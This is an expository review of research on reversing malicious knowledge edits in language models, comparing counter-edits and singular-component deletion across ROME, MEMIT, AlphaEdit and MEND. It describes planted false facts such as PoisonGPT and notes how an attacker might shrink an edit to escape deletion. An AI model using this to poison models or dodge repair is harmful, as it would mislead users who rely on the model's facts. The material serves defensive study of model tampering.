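Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested how much is left after an edit and a counter-edit. Their procedure, Round-Edit, changes a fact from o₁ to an intermediate object o* and then back:

(s, r, o₁ → o*), then (s, r, o* → o₁)

The experiment used facts with several right answers, so that the unedited answers would show whether anything besides o₁ had changed. The facts came from Wikidata, an open knowledge base, and covered relations such as "educated at" and "received award", with fewer than ten answers for each subject. For example, James J. Lovelace, an American general, attended the US Army Command and General Staff College, the US Military Academy, Indiana University and two other colleges. Round-Edit changed the model's answer for his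 college to the Cranbrook Educational Community and then back to the Command and General Staff College. The experiment then tested how these edits had affected the model's knowledge of the other four colleges.

The dataset has 2,500 easy cases and 2,500 hard ones. In the easy cases, the other correct answers resemble the restored one, as Lovelace's colleges do, while in the hard cases they are less closely related. One hard case concerns the awards of the Israeli journalist Uri Avnery, where the intermediate object was "Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic".

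Li and colleagues ran four methods on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and measured the following:

- The success score is the share of edits after which the model rated the new object above the old one, averaged over the edit and the counter-edit.
- Distortion compares the probabilities of the right answers, scaled to add up to one, before and after the round trip. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.
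- The ignore rate is the share of the other right answers whose probability was lower after the round trip than in the original model.
- The failure rate is the share of cases in which more than half of the other right answers lost probability.

The table gives distortion and ignore rate, with the easy half before the slash and the hard half after it. The distortion figures must have been multiplied by 100, since the divergence can't exceed 1.

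| Method | Distortion, GPT-2 XL | Ignore rate, GPT-2 XL | Distortion, GPT-J | Ignore rate, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 6.5 / 11.4 | 74% / 81% | 9.6 / 16.1 | 96% / 97% |
| MEND | 6.5 / 9.7 | 88% / 91% | 8.6 / 14.4 | 91% / 88% |
| ROME | 7.8 / 14.9 | 67% / 74% | 6.9 / 14.0 | 67% / 79% |
| MEMIT | 5.9 / 10.3 | 50% / 53% | 6.4 / 13.5 | 57% / 72% |
| MEMIT with several answers | 3.1 / 2.7 | 5% / 3% | 2.1 / 2.7 | 2% / 4% |

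ROME's success score, which measures only whether the restored answer ranks above the planted one, was between 99.7% and 99.9% throughout. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME distorted the other answers more than any other method. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, editing Joe Biden's birthplace and then editing it back left the model less able to answer "Scranton" or "America" when asked where he was born.

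The ignore rate counts any loss of probability, however small. If editing and restoring had changed the probabilities at random, about half of them would have fallen. MEMIT's 50% on GPT-2 XL is therefore no worse than chance, while the 96% for fine-tuning on GPT-J shows a consistent loss. Overshooting would explain that loss. Each edit pushes the probability of one answer towards one, and the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one, so the other correct answers become less likely.

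MEND's distortion on GPT-2 XL also looks better than it should, because its success score there was only about 80% and failed edits can't cause much distortion.

These results come from conditions that favour the repairer. Li and colleagues had made the edits themselves, so they knew the subject, relation, answer, method and settings. An exact cancellation would have given zero distortion. With ROME, the key is nearly the same in both edits, so most of the remaining distortion probably comes from the target value that the search found.

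### Restoring several answers at once

To reduce the distortion, Li and colleagues propose Multi-Label Edit, which uses MEMIT to insert three correct answers for the same subject and relation in one batch. All three have the same key, and a matrix gives only one output per key. MEMIT minimises the squared error over the batch, so the output is close to the average of the three target values, and no single answer gets all the probability.

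Multi-Label Edit reduced the ignore rate to between 2% and 5%. It also reduced the failure rate from between 45% and 70% with plain MEMIT to below 2%. But on GPT-J, it lowered the success score on the hard half from 99.7% to 80.3%.

A low ignore rate means only that the other right answers did not become less likely than before. They may have become more likely, so a low ignore rate doesn't show that the original probabilities were restored, and the remaining distortion of 2 to 3 shows that they weren't. The repairer also needs to know the other right answers. Li and colleagues took them from a knowledge base, which lists true answers but doesn't record which of them the model used to favour.

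### How well a counter-edit removes the planted answer

Removing the planted answer worked much better. In a separate test, Li and colleagues overwrote one edit with another that had the same subject and relation but a third object. With ROME, both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J ranked the newest object above the previous one in 99.8% of cases. The probability of the previous answer fell by 97% on GPT-2 XL and 94% on GPT-J. MEMIT reduced it by 89% on GPT-J but by only 32% on GPT-2 XL, where a single MEMIT edit succeeded only 79% of the time.

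The counter-edit has to use the same subject as the attack. Suppose an attacker changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a repairer who has seen the claim tries to fix it by changing Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Li and colleagues tested pairs of edits like this. With ROME and MEMIT, the second edit changed the probability of the attacker's statement by less than 2%. Fine-tuning and MEND, which work from the whole sentence and don't attach the edit to the subject's key, reduced it by 60% to 97%.

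### Going back and forth in newer models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, ran a related experiment on Llama 3 8B with three newer editors: AlphaEdit, UltraEdit, and RLEdit, which chooses its updates by reinforcement learning. They inserted 1,000 correct answers from zsRE in the first round, replaced them with false ones in the second, and inserted the correct ones again in the third.

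The test was a multiple-choice question that offered both the newly inserted answer and the answer the unedited model gave. An edited model often writes the new answer but picks the old one when offered both, which Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. With RLEdit, for example, the model wrote the new answer in 72.5% of cases after the first round but chose it in only 41.9%. The table shows how often, after each round, the model chose the answer inserted in that round.

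| Editor | Correct answer inserted | False answer inserted | Correct answer inserted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The unedited model already chose the correct answer 33.7% of the time, so RLEdit and UltraEdit had little effect that could be lost. With AlphaEdit, the same edit was 23 points less effective after the model had been edited and restored. Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated edits leave residues that permanently reduce the model's reversibility.

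The evidence for "permanently" is weak. Each round inserted a thousand facts at once, which degrades a model in other ways, and with some kinds of added text AlphaEdit scored higher in the third round than in the first. For instance, when the question came with a passage contradicting the correct answer, the model chose the correct answer 60.8% of the time in the third round, up from 53.6% in the first. The third round also returned the model to the first edit's answer, whereas a repair should return it to the answer from before any edit. The study therefore shows how a fact responds to repeated edits, but gives only indirect evidence on whether a counter-edit can restore the original. Jiang and colleagues include re-editing as a baseline for their selective repair method, which aims to restore the model's original output.

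Some systems avoid the problem by keeping a record of each edit. *OneEdit* (2024) caches the parameters of every edit, so an operator could remove an edit by subtracting its stored update, without searching for a target value. The paper also reports that fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT leave remnants after repeated edits to the same fact. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) ties each edit to a separate lookup key. Deleting the key restores the model's earlier prediction while the other edits keep working. Both systems help people undo their own edits, but an attacker has no reason to use them.

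### What the repairer has to know

Deleting singular components requires only the edited matrix, but to make a counter-edit the repairer must know the subject, the relation and an answer to put back. A paraphrase of the attacker's prompt will probably work, because ROME takes its key from the subject alone and uses the prompt only in the search for the value.

A repairer who doesn't know the fact may be able to recover part of it from the weights. EditScope, a tuning procedure from Youssef and colleagues, recovered the planted object of most ROME edits, and its accuracy was still above 85% on relations missing from the training edits. Accuracy was over 99% on MEND edits, 91% on MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, and 66% on MEMIT edits to Mistral 7B.

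Youssef and colleagues attribute the high scores to overfitting, in which the edit makes the planted object far too probable, so the tuned model easily finds it. They believe AlphaEdit avoids this, which would explain why EditScope fails on its edits.

A counter-edit also requires knowing the subject of the edit. A repairer who learns that the object is "Paris" could ask the model about many buildings, people and companies and look for cases where it answers "Paris" with unusual certainty. This search could fail if the subject is obscure.

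### The true answer and the former answer

The repairer can usually look up the true answer, but the model may never have given it. In Youssef and colleagues' experiments, the unedited Qwen2.5 continued "Charles Nungesser is native to" with "the United States", although Nungesser was a French fighter pilot. The edit changed the answer to "Mumbai". A counter-edit to "France" would make the model more accurate than it was before the attack, but restoring its original answer would put back an error.

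Such errors are common, especially in small models. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer to only 22.2% of the 10,000 factual statements that Meng and colleagues took from zsRE. In the examples in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, every earlier prediction restored by deleting a key was wrong.

Most users would rather have "France". The former answer matters to someone who has to show that the repaired model is the one that passed an earlier safety test, or who is measuring whether a repair method works. They might find it in old logs or published test results. They could also test the reversed statement, which a ROME edit doesn't change. If the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle", its old answer for the Space Needle's location was probably "Seattle". This works only for facts that the model knows well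 in both directions.

The edited model may also still contain the old answer. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, looked for it without changing any weights. They trained a sequence of 16 vectors to make an edited model give its earlier answer when placed before a question. In one example, an edited model that had called a player a midfielder called him a quarterback again. They trained on 1,000 edited facts and tested on 1,000 others, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80.07% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat window, reached 49.0%.

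The ROME formula suggests why this might work. For any key k, the edited matrix returns Wk + (aᵀk)g. Text placed before the subject changes the key, and if the new key has a smaller aᵀk, the output contains less of the planted gap g and is closer to what the original matrix would have returned. Baser and colleagues did not test ROME, but MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the same matrices in a similar way. The vectors also improved factual recall in unedited models by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting, so part of their effect may be unrelated to edits.

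A repairer could use the method to recover the former answer and then edit it back into the model. But Baser and colleagues trained the vectors on the original answers and the original model's probabilities, and anyone who has that model can simply roll back to it. A repairer without it could record the tampered model's answers to other questions, make practice edits that change those answers, train the vectors on them, and then use the vectors when asking about the suspect fact. It is untested whether vectors trained this way would also recover the answer that the attacker's earlier edit replaced.

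## Deleting the largest components of an edited matrix

A counter-edit requires the repairer to know which fact the attacker changed. Youssef and colleagues presented a repair that doesn't at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The repairer replaces the edited matrix W' with its bottom-rank approximation, which leaves out the k largest singular components. This requires one decomposition but no training or original weights. The matrix has 4,096 components in Llama 3 8B, and Youssef and colleagues deleted at most 15 in their main experiment.

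The method relies on ROME edits being large. To make the model answer "Paris", an edit has to outweigh everything else in the network that favours "Seattle", so Youssef and colleagues expected the planted object to be "overly present" in the edited matrix and to show up in its first few components.

### A matrix small enough to check by hand

Let W be the 4 × 4 diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2, 1 and 1, and let keys 1 to 4 be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. W maps each key to a multiple of itself. An attacker adds 10 at row 3, column 4, so that key 4 returns (0, 0, 10, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0, 1).

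The singular values of the edited matrix are about 10.1, 3, 2 and 0.1. The first component contains the attacker's 10, but it also contains about 99% of the two 1s on the diagonal, because a piece that takes them in is slightly larger than the 10 alone. Deleting it has these effects:

| Key | Output before the attack | Output after the attack | Output after deleting the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
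| Key 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Key 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Key 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.01, −0.10) |
| Key 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 10, 1) | (0, 0, 0.00, 0.01) |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 10, 1) | (3, 0, 0.00, 0.01) |

The planted 10 is gone, and keys 1 and 2 work as before. But keys 3 and 4 now return almost nothing instead of their old outputs, even though the attacker never touched key 3.

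A general formula explains both losses. The ROME update is W' = W + g aᵀ, where g is the planted gap and a is the vector that picks out the edited key. If the update is much larger than W, deleting the first component leaves approximately

(I − ĝĝᵀ) W (I − ââᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and ĝ and â are g and a scaled to length one. The bracket on the right removes the part of every key that points along a. The bracket on the left removes the part of every output that points along g. In between, the original W works as it did before the attack. In the example, a is the fourth position of the key and g is the third position of the output, so column 4 and row 3 of W become almost zero.

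The deletion works badly for key 4 because that key points entirely along a, as an edited key does when C is the identity matrix. In a real model, C⁻¹ turns a away from directions that many keys share, but the edited key k* still has a part in those directions. The last row of the table is a small example of this, in which the edited subject has the key (1, 0, 0, 1) and many other keys share its first position. With a suitable C, ROME would compute the same a for this key and add the same 10 in the same place. Deleting the first component then restores the 3, which is most of the old output, and loses only the 1.

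ROME turns a away from k* to protect other facts, which also makes the edit easier to find. It scales a so that aᵀk* = 1, so a has length 1/(‖k*‖ cos θ), where θ is the angle between a and k*. A larger angle therefore makes a longer. This makes the update larger too, because its size is the length of g times the length of a.

A smaller edit is harder to remove. If the attacker adds 2.5 instead of 10, the singular values are about 3, 2.85, 2 and 0.35, and the largest component belongs to key 1. Deleting it destroys an unedited association and leaves the edit intact. The repairer has to delete a second component to reach the edit.

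### How well the first component matches a real edit

Deleting the first k components removes everything that W' outputs along their output directions, u₁ to uₖ. If g lies entirely within those directions, the planted gap disappears. Youssef and colleagues measured how nearly this holds for ROME edits from 10 relations. They write the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the row directions they compare are output directions here. The table gives the average cosine between the directions of the update and each component, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

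| Component | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In GPT-2 XL, the first component has practically the same output direction as the edit. In GPT-J, the edit is mostly split between two components, whose output directions have cosines of 0.77 and 0.45 with that of the edit. Different components have output directions at right angles to each other, so the squared cosines can be added, which gives about 0.8. Qwen2.5 7B shows a similar pattern to GPT-J, with lower values.

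Llama 3 is like the example with 2.5. No component matches the edit well on average, and the standard deviations are about as large as the averages (0.35 for the second component). The edit is probably in different components for different facts, or spread over several.

A high cosine shows that the deletion will remove the edit, but not that it will restore the old answer. In the 4 × 4 example, the cosine between g and the first component's output direction is 0.995, but key 4 still loses its old output. The two directions differ slightly because the first component has absorbed that output.

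### The test on 310 edits

Youssef and colleagues took 310 facts from CounterFact, ten from each of 31 relations, and used ROME to edit them one at a time in four models. After each edit, they deleted the k largest components of the edited matrix, for k from 0 to 15. They measured how often the model gave the planted answer (editing accuracy) and how often its next token matched the original model's (reversal accuracy). With nothing deleted, editing accuracy was 100% and reversal accuracy was below 1% in all four models. The table shows the results for k = 1 and for the k that gave the highest reversal accuracy.

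| Model | Reversal / editing accuracy, k = 1 | Best k | Reversal accuracy | Editing accuracy | KL divergence, edited → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% / 7.4% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% / 60.7% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% / 95.5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% / 62.9% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 → 1.62 |

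These results match the pattern in the cosines. In GPT-2 XL, one deletion removes most edits. In GPT-J, a second deletion reduces editing accuracy from 61% to 7%. In Llama 3, the edits disappear gradually, with 66% left after two deletions, 50% after three and 20% after five. The "up to 94%" in the abstract is for GPT-2 XL, and the other models are well below it.

Repairs removed the planted answer more often than they restored the original. After the best repair of GPT-J, the model gave the original answer in 80% of cases, the planted answer in about 2%, and some other answer in the remaining 18% or so.

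The KL divergence varies widely across prompts. For Qwen2.5 the standard deviation is 3.2, twice the average of 1.6. So the probabilities for most prompts probably returned close to their original values, while those for the quarter that still gave the planted answer hardly changed.

Youssef and colleagues repeated the test with r-ROME, a corrected version of ROME meant to stop models from collapsing after many edits in a row. The best reversal accuracies were almost the same as with ROME, at 94.5%, 78.7%, 79.7% and 62.9%. They also built a second dataset from the knowledge base YAGO, with 15 relations that are more varied and have longer answers, such as who directed a film or which river another river flows into. The best accuracies on this dataset were 97.1% for GPT-2 XL, 84.3% for GPT-J and 72.9% for Llama 3.

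PoisonGPT is GPT-J with one ROME edit, so the GPT-J figures suggest how well deletion would work on it if the genuine model were not public. Someone with only the tampered copy could delete 14 components and expect the Gagarin answer to disappear, with a roughly 80% chance of getting the same first token as the original GPT-J. Rolling back to the genuine model guarantees both results and restores all its other behavior.

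The old answer can come back only if the edited model still contains it. By the formula above, deletion restores the old value except for what W stored along a and g, and other layers may supply the rest. Later work by Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026), *One Mask to Rule Them All*, supports this. They report that edits suppress a model's knowledge rather than overwrite it, and use this to explain why facts related to an edited one don't change along with it. The two papers share authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

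### Answers that came back only roughly

Youssef and colleagues print five randomly chosen ROME examples for each model, with five tokens of output. Of these 20 answers, 11 are the same as the original model's, word for word. The repaired GPT-2 XL again places the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in "Athens, Greece." after an edit that had moved it to Glasgow. Some of the others are less successful:

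| Model | Prompt | Original answer | Planted answer | Answer after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Tim Tebow plays | for the New York Mets | soccer | for the New York Jets |
| Llama 3 | Doug Paisley, who holds a citizenship from | Canada, is a singer | Belgium | the United States, is |
| Llama 3 | Immaculate Machine, that was started in | 2003 by the | Sheffield | Sheffield in 1990 |
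| Qwen2.5 | Armin Hofmann, who holds a citizenship from | Switzerland, was born in | Romania | Switzerland, is a Swiss |
| Qwen2.5 | BMW 5 Series, created by | the German car manufacturer BMW | Nissan | Nissan, was released in |

Youssef and colleagues argue that where the new output differs from the original, it is still close in meaning, citing the Mets and the Jets as an example. That is generous, because the Mets play baseball and the Jets play American football, so the repaired model has changed Tebow's sport, though he did play for both organisations. A user who asked the repaired model about Doug Paisley's citizenship would get a wrong answer where the original model had given the right one. The planted answer survived in two of the 20 examples, both in the newer models.

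Even when the deletion doesn't recover the exact original answer, the model often gives one of the right type, such as a country for a citizenship or a New York team for an athlete. The deletion may remove some of the detail stored about the subject along with the edit, while the part of the subject's key that it shares with many other subjects still produces the usual output.

### Choosing k without the original model

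Youssef and colleagues chose the best k for each model by comparing the repaired outputs with the original ones on the same 310 edits for which they report results. Someone repairing an edited model couldn't make this comparison.

For ROME edits, the exact value of k matters little as long as it is large enough. Using k = 15 for every model would have given reversal accuracies of 93.9%, 78.7%, 80.0% and 62.6%, each at most 1.3 points below the best for that model. Each edit counts for 0.3 points, so results for neighbouring values of k differ by only a few edits. Too small a k lowers accuracy much more. At k = 2, which works well in GPT-J, Llama 3 gave its original answer in only 28% of cases. Llama 3 also did best at the largest k tested, so deleting more components might have helped further.

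Jiang and colleagues partly solve this problem. As part of their selective method, they delete a fixed number of components, 256 of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 and 512 in each larger model, whatever editing method the attacker used. They tested this with rephrased prompts on models with 100 ROME edits from CounterFact in the same matrix. Because some edits don't carry over to the new wording, the edited models already agreed with the original models on some of the prompts.

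| Model | Next token matches the original, edited model | Next token matches the original, after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 31% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 79% |

These figures are close to those for single edits with a carefully chosen k, even though more than 20 times as many components were deleted. Deleting too many components therefore seems to do little harm on the edited prompts when the edits come from ROME. Jiang and colleagues list the quality of this deletion as one limitation of their method, because the method uses the result as the target for its repair. They add that there are few other practical ways to approximate the original model without access to it.

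A fixed k is less safe when the repairer doesn't know the editing method. In Llama 3, the k that restored the most answers ranged from 1 for MEND to 2,162 for AlphaEdit. An attacker could also try to make an edit too small to be among the top components. ROME's search for v* raises the probability of the planted answer, and an attacker who stopped the search as soon as the answer changed would get a smaller g and a smaller update. Youssef and colleagues did not test edits designed to evade the deletion.

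Someone who suspects a particular prompt could raise k until the answer changes and then settles. This doesn't require the original model, but the stable answer may still be the planted one. In Qwen2.5, reversal accuracy barely changes between k = 10 and k = 15, and a quarter of the planted answers remain at k = 15. Someone without a suspect prompt could not choose k this way.

Anyone repairing a model this way also has to know which matrix was edited. In the reversal tests, Youssef and colleagues already knew this and deleted components only from the edited matrices. Their row-similarity test identifies the edited matrix in the GPT models but not in Llama 3, where it could be in any of 32 layers. Deleting 15 components from the candidate matrix in every layer would remove 480 components to reverse an edit to one matrix, and the experiments don't show how that would affect the model.

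### Agreement on one token

Reversal accuracy and KL divergence both cover only the next token after the prompt, which makes them a weak test when the original answer was generic. In the YAGO examples, the unedited GPT-J completed "The director of Darkman is" with "a man who has been", and gave the same five tokens for the director of *The Mirror* and the founder of Tune Hotels. After the repair, all three prompts produced these words again and counted as successes. But a model that had lost all its knowledge of *Darkman* would probably produce the same words. In such cases, a match shows that the planted name is gone, but it is very little evidence that the model's knowledge of the subject has returned.

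Jiang and colleagues defend the one-token measure by arguing that the first token of a factual answer largely determines what follows, so it's enough to get that token right. To test this, they took edited models that had not yet been repaired, forced them to begin with the original model's first token, and compared the tokens that followed with the original model's, up to a length of ten. With ROME edits, the first token matched the original in only 0% to 5% of cases before it was forced. After it was forced, the later tokens matched 39% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 55% in Mistral 7B and 54% in Llama 3.

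The first token has a strong influence, as they claim. But about half of the later tokens still differed, and a factual answer can go wrong in those tokens, as "the New York Jets" did. The figures might be higher for repaired models, which no longer contain most of the edit, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### The rest of the model

The formula for the 4 × 4 example implies that deletion affects every fact that uses the matrix, because it removes a direction from all outputs. Losing one direction out of 4,096 may not matter much. But when the components match the edit poorly, as in Llama 3, deleting 15 of them mostly removes what the model learned in training.

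Youssef and colleagues looked for such damage by running Llama 3 on six standard tasks after each of 310 separate ROME edits, with and without the deletion at k = 15. Five of the tasks test language skills, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether a film review is positive. The sixth, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as history, law and mathematics. The repaired models scored about the same as the edited ones, and their scores varied less from one edit to the next. Youssef and colleagues conclude that the deletion does not harm performance.

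This comparison is with the edited model, but a user would want a comparison with the original. The choice of baseline may make little difference, because a single ROME edit barely changes such scores, as PoisonGPT showed. A more serious gap is that only MMLU depends much on facts, and it covers general knowledge. The test could therefore miss a loss of detail about particular people and places, which the citizenship example suggests. A direct check would count how many unedited facts the model still gets right after the deletion. Youssef and colleagues measured reversal accuracy and KL divergence only on the edited facts.

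Their experiment with Wikipedia passages gives some indirect evidence, because it also covered unedited matrices, where any change in the output is damage. The unedited GPT-J and Llama 3 averaged about 1.4 different continuations per passage. Every passage has at least one, so the continuation can have changed for at most 37 of the 100 passages. For the other 63 or more, deleting up to 15 of the largest components did not change the next five tokens, which is reassuring for ordinary text.

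### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. None of the four has more than about 8 billion parameters. Reversal accuracy is highest in the oldest and smallest model and lowest in the newest. Youssef and colleagues note that the approach works better with smaller models such as GPT-2 XL.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B is slightly smaller than Llama 3 8B and did much worse. The models also differ in their training data, their architecture and the layer that ROME edits, so four of them aren't enough to separate the causes. In these results, the first component matches the edit less well in the two newer models than in the two older ones. If that continues, anyone repairing a current model would have to delete more components to reach the same edit. Jiang and colleagues' tests in September 2026 don't resolve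 this, because the two models they add, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, are older than Llama 3 and no larger.

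## Edits spread over many matrices or many facts

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND spread an edit over five or six matrices. To reverse such edits, Youssef and colleagues deleted the k largest components of each edited matrix at once, using the same k throughout. They could not run every method on every model because they had limited computing power and their editing software lacked some settings.

The table gives the k that restored the most answers after a single edit. The number of components in a matrix equals the length of its shorter side, which is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B, and 4,096 in the other three models.

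| Method | Model | Best k | Share of components deleted | Reversal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 1 | under 0.1% | 74% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | under 0.1% | 71% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 0.9% | 55% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 1.3% | 75% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 30% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 53% | 64% |

### MEMIT and MEND

Reversing a MEMIT edit requires deleting more components than reversing a ROME edit, probably because MEMIT spreads the change over five matrices, so each receives a smaller update. In Mistral, 89% of the planted answers survived after the deletion of eight components, 32% after 20, and 2% after 54.

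In Qwen2.5, the deletion removed MEMIT edits better than ROME edits but restored fewer original answers. At k = 15, the model still gave the planted answer in 12% of cases after a MEMIT edit and 25% after a ROME edit. It gave its original answer in 47% of cases after MEMIT and 63% after ROME. Even at the best k, about 39% of answers were neither the planted one nor the original. The best k is also partly due to chance, since going from 33 to 34 lowered reversal accuracy by six points.

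The unedited Qwen2.5 continued "The official language of Timurid Empire is" with "Persian", and the edit changed this to "Portuguese". After the deletion, the model began a multiple-choice question, "( ) A. English". For the country where Ozumba is located, it wrote "X, where the X" instead of its original "Nigeria". The deletion restored neither original answer, though the multiple-choice format alone isn't a sign of damage, because the unedited model sometimes produces it too.

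MEND edits are nearly the opposite. One deletion removed the planted answer in all GPT-2 XL cases and over 99% of GPT-J cases. This fits how MEND works. *MetaKE* (2026), which presents another editing method, attributes MEND's speed to the low-rank structure of the gradients it starts from. When an update has few components, a single large one can account for almost all of it.

Deleting more components after that lowered reversal accuracy. In GPT-J, it fell from 71% at k = 1 to 11% at k = 2, and had recovered only to 55% by k = 15. In GPT-2 XL, it fell to 20% at k = 3 and recovered to 65%. Youssef and colleagues don't explain the drop. Presumably the model needs the second or third component of at least one edited matrix for most prompts. In GPT-J, k = 2 restored 73% of answers after a ROME edit, so a value of k that works well for one editing method can work very badly for another.

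### Why AlphaEdit edits are less prominent

AlphaEdit's projection keeps edits out of the directions that preserved facts use. Youssef and colleagues believe this makes the edits less pronounced, so they no longer appear among the largest components.

The formula from Fang and colleagues shows how small such an update can be. For one fact, it reduces to

Δ = g(Pk\*)ᵀ / (1 + p²)

where Δ is the change to the matrix, g is the gap between the target value and the old one, P is the projection, and p is the length of Pk\*, the part of the edited key that the projection keeps. The size of Δ is the length of g multiplied by p/(1 + p²). This fraction is never more than one half, which it reaches at p = 1, so the update is at most half as large as the gap. ROME has no such limit, because it has to return the planted value exactly and makes the update as large as that requires.

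The 1 in the denominator comes from a penalty on large updates. The projection shrinks the update further if it leaves little of the key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise notes that the projection weakens the update for the target fact, especially when much of that fact's key lies in directions that other facts use.

The 4 × 4 matrix from the deletion example, with 3, 2, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, shows why a small update is harder to repair. There the attacker added 10 at row 3, column 4, and the edit dominated the first component. Suppose the attacker adds only 0.8 in the same place and spreads the rest of the edit over other matrices. The singular values are now about 3, 2, 1.48 and 0.68, and the edit is mostly in the third component, so the repairer has to delete the first three components to remove it. Key 4 then returns (0, 0, −0.21, 0.31).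 The planted 0.8 is gone and about a third of the old output is left, but keys 1 and 2, which the attacker never touched, now return nothing.

Youssef and colleagues measured how closely the components match ROME updates but did not do the same for AlphaEdit, so their explanation rests on indirect evidence, including the depth of the deletion and EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit edits.

Preserved facts can still depend slightly on the directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused. Fang and colleagues include any direction whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the effect on preserved facts in Llama 3 8B and found that it grew as edits accumulated, often exceeding that of MEMIT. After many AlphaEdit edits, a repairer may therefore have to restore facts that nobody meant to change.

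### A thousand facts

Youssef and colleagues also inserted 1,000 facts from CounterFact into each model, left out the edits that had failed, and deleted components from every edited matrix. They did this once with all the facts in a single batch and once with ten sequential batches of 100. To save computation, they tested only every fifth value of k in the batch experiment. The table shows the best k, its share of the components, and the reversal accuracy.

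| Method | Model | One batch of 1,000 | Ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | not tested | k = 750 (47%): 81% |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | k = 105 (3%): 59% | k = 125 (3%): 59% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | k = 490 (12%): 67% | not tested |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | k = 1,065 (30%): 47% | k = 565 (16%): 49% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | k = 550 (34%): 81% | k = 465 (29%): 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | k = 1,065 (26%): 63% | k = 1,165 (28%): 62% |

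MEMIT edits of a thousand facts were harder to reverse than edits of one. Reversal accuracy fell by about eight points in both Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the best k rose from 54 to 490 in Mistral and from 33 to 1,065 in Qwen2.5. This is mathematically expected, since a few components cannot contain a change whose rank may be as high as a thousand.

With AlphaEdit, the number of facts made almost no difference to accuracy. The best k in Llama 3 even fell by about half, from 2,162 for one fact to 1,065 for a thousand. This may be because a thousand edits together make a larger and more visible update, or because accuracy changes so little between these values of k that the exact peak means little. Editing the facts together or in sequence also made little difference.

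Jiang and colleagues compare the methods more directly, because they deleted the same number of components from a given model whichever method had made its 100 edits. Besides ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they tested SimIE, which adjusts a series of ROME edits to resemble a single batch of edits, still in one matrix. The table shows how often the next token after the deletion matched the original model's on rephrased prompts.

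| Model | ROME (one matrix) | SimIE (one matrix) | MEMIT (several) | AlphaEdit (several) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 97% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-J | 81% | 81% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 89% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 72% | 61% | 51% |

The large drop occurs with the methods that change several matrices. Jiang and colleagues say the likely reason is that these methods distribute the edit across layers. Inserting the facts as a batch doesn't explain the difficulty, since SimIE's results are close to ROME's. With many edits, AlphaEdit's projection seems to add less difficulty than spreading the edit does, because AlphaEdit was harder to reverse than MEMIT in only two of the five models.

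The deletion achieved almost nothing on GPT-J. The repaired model matched the original on 40% of the prompts, but the edited model already matched it on 35% after MEMIT and 36% after AlphaEdit, before any repair.

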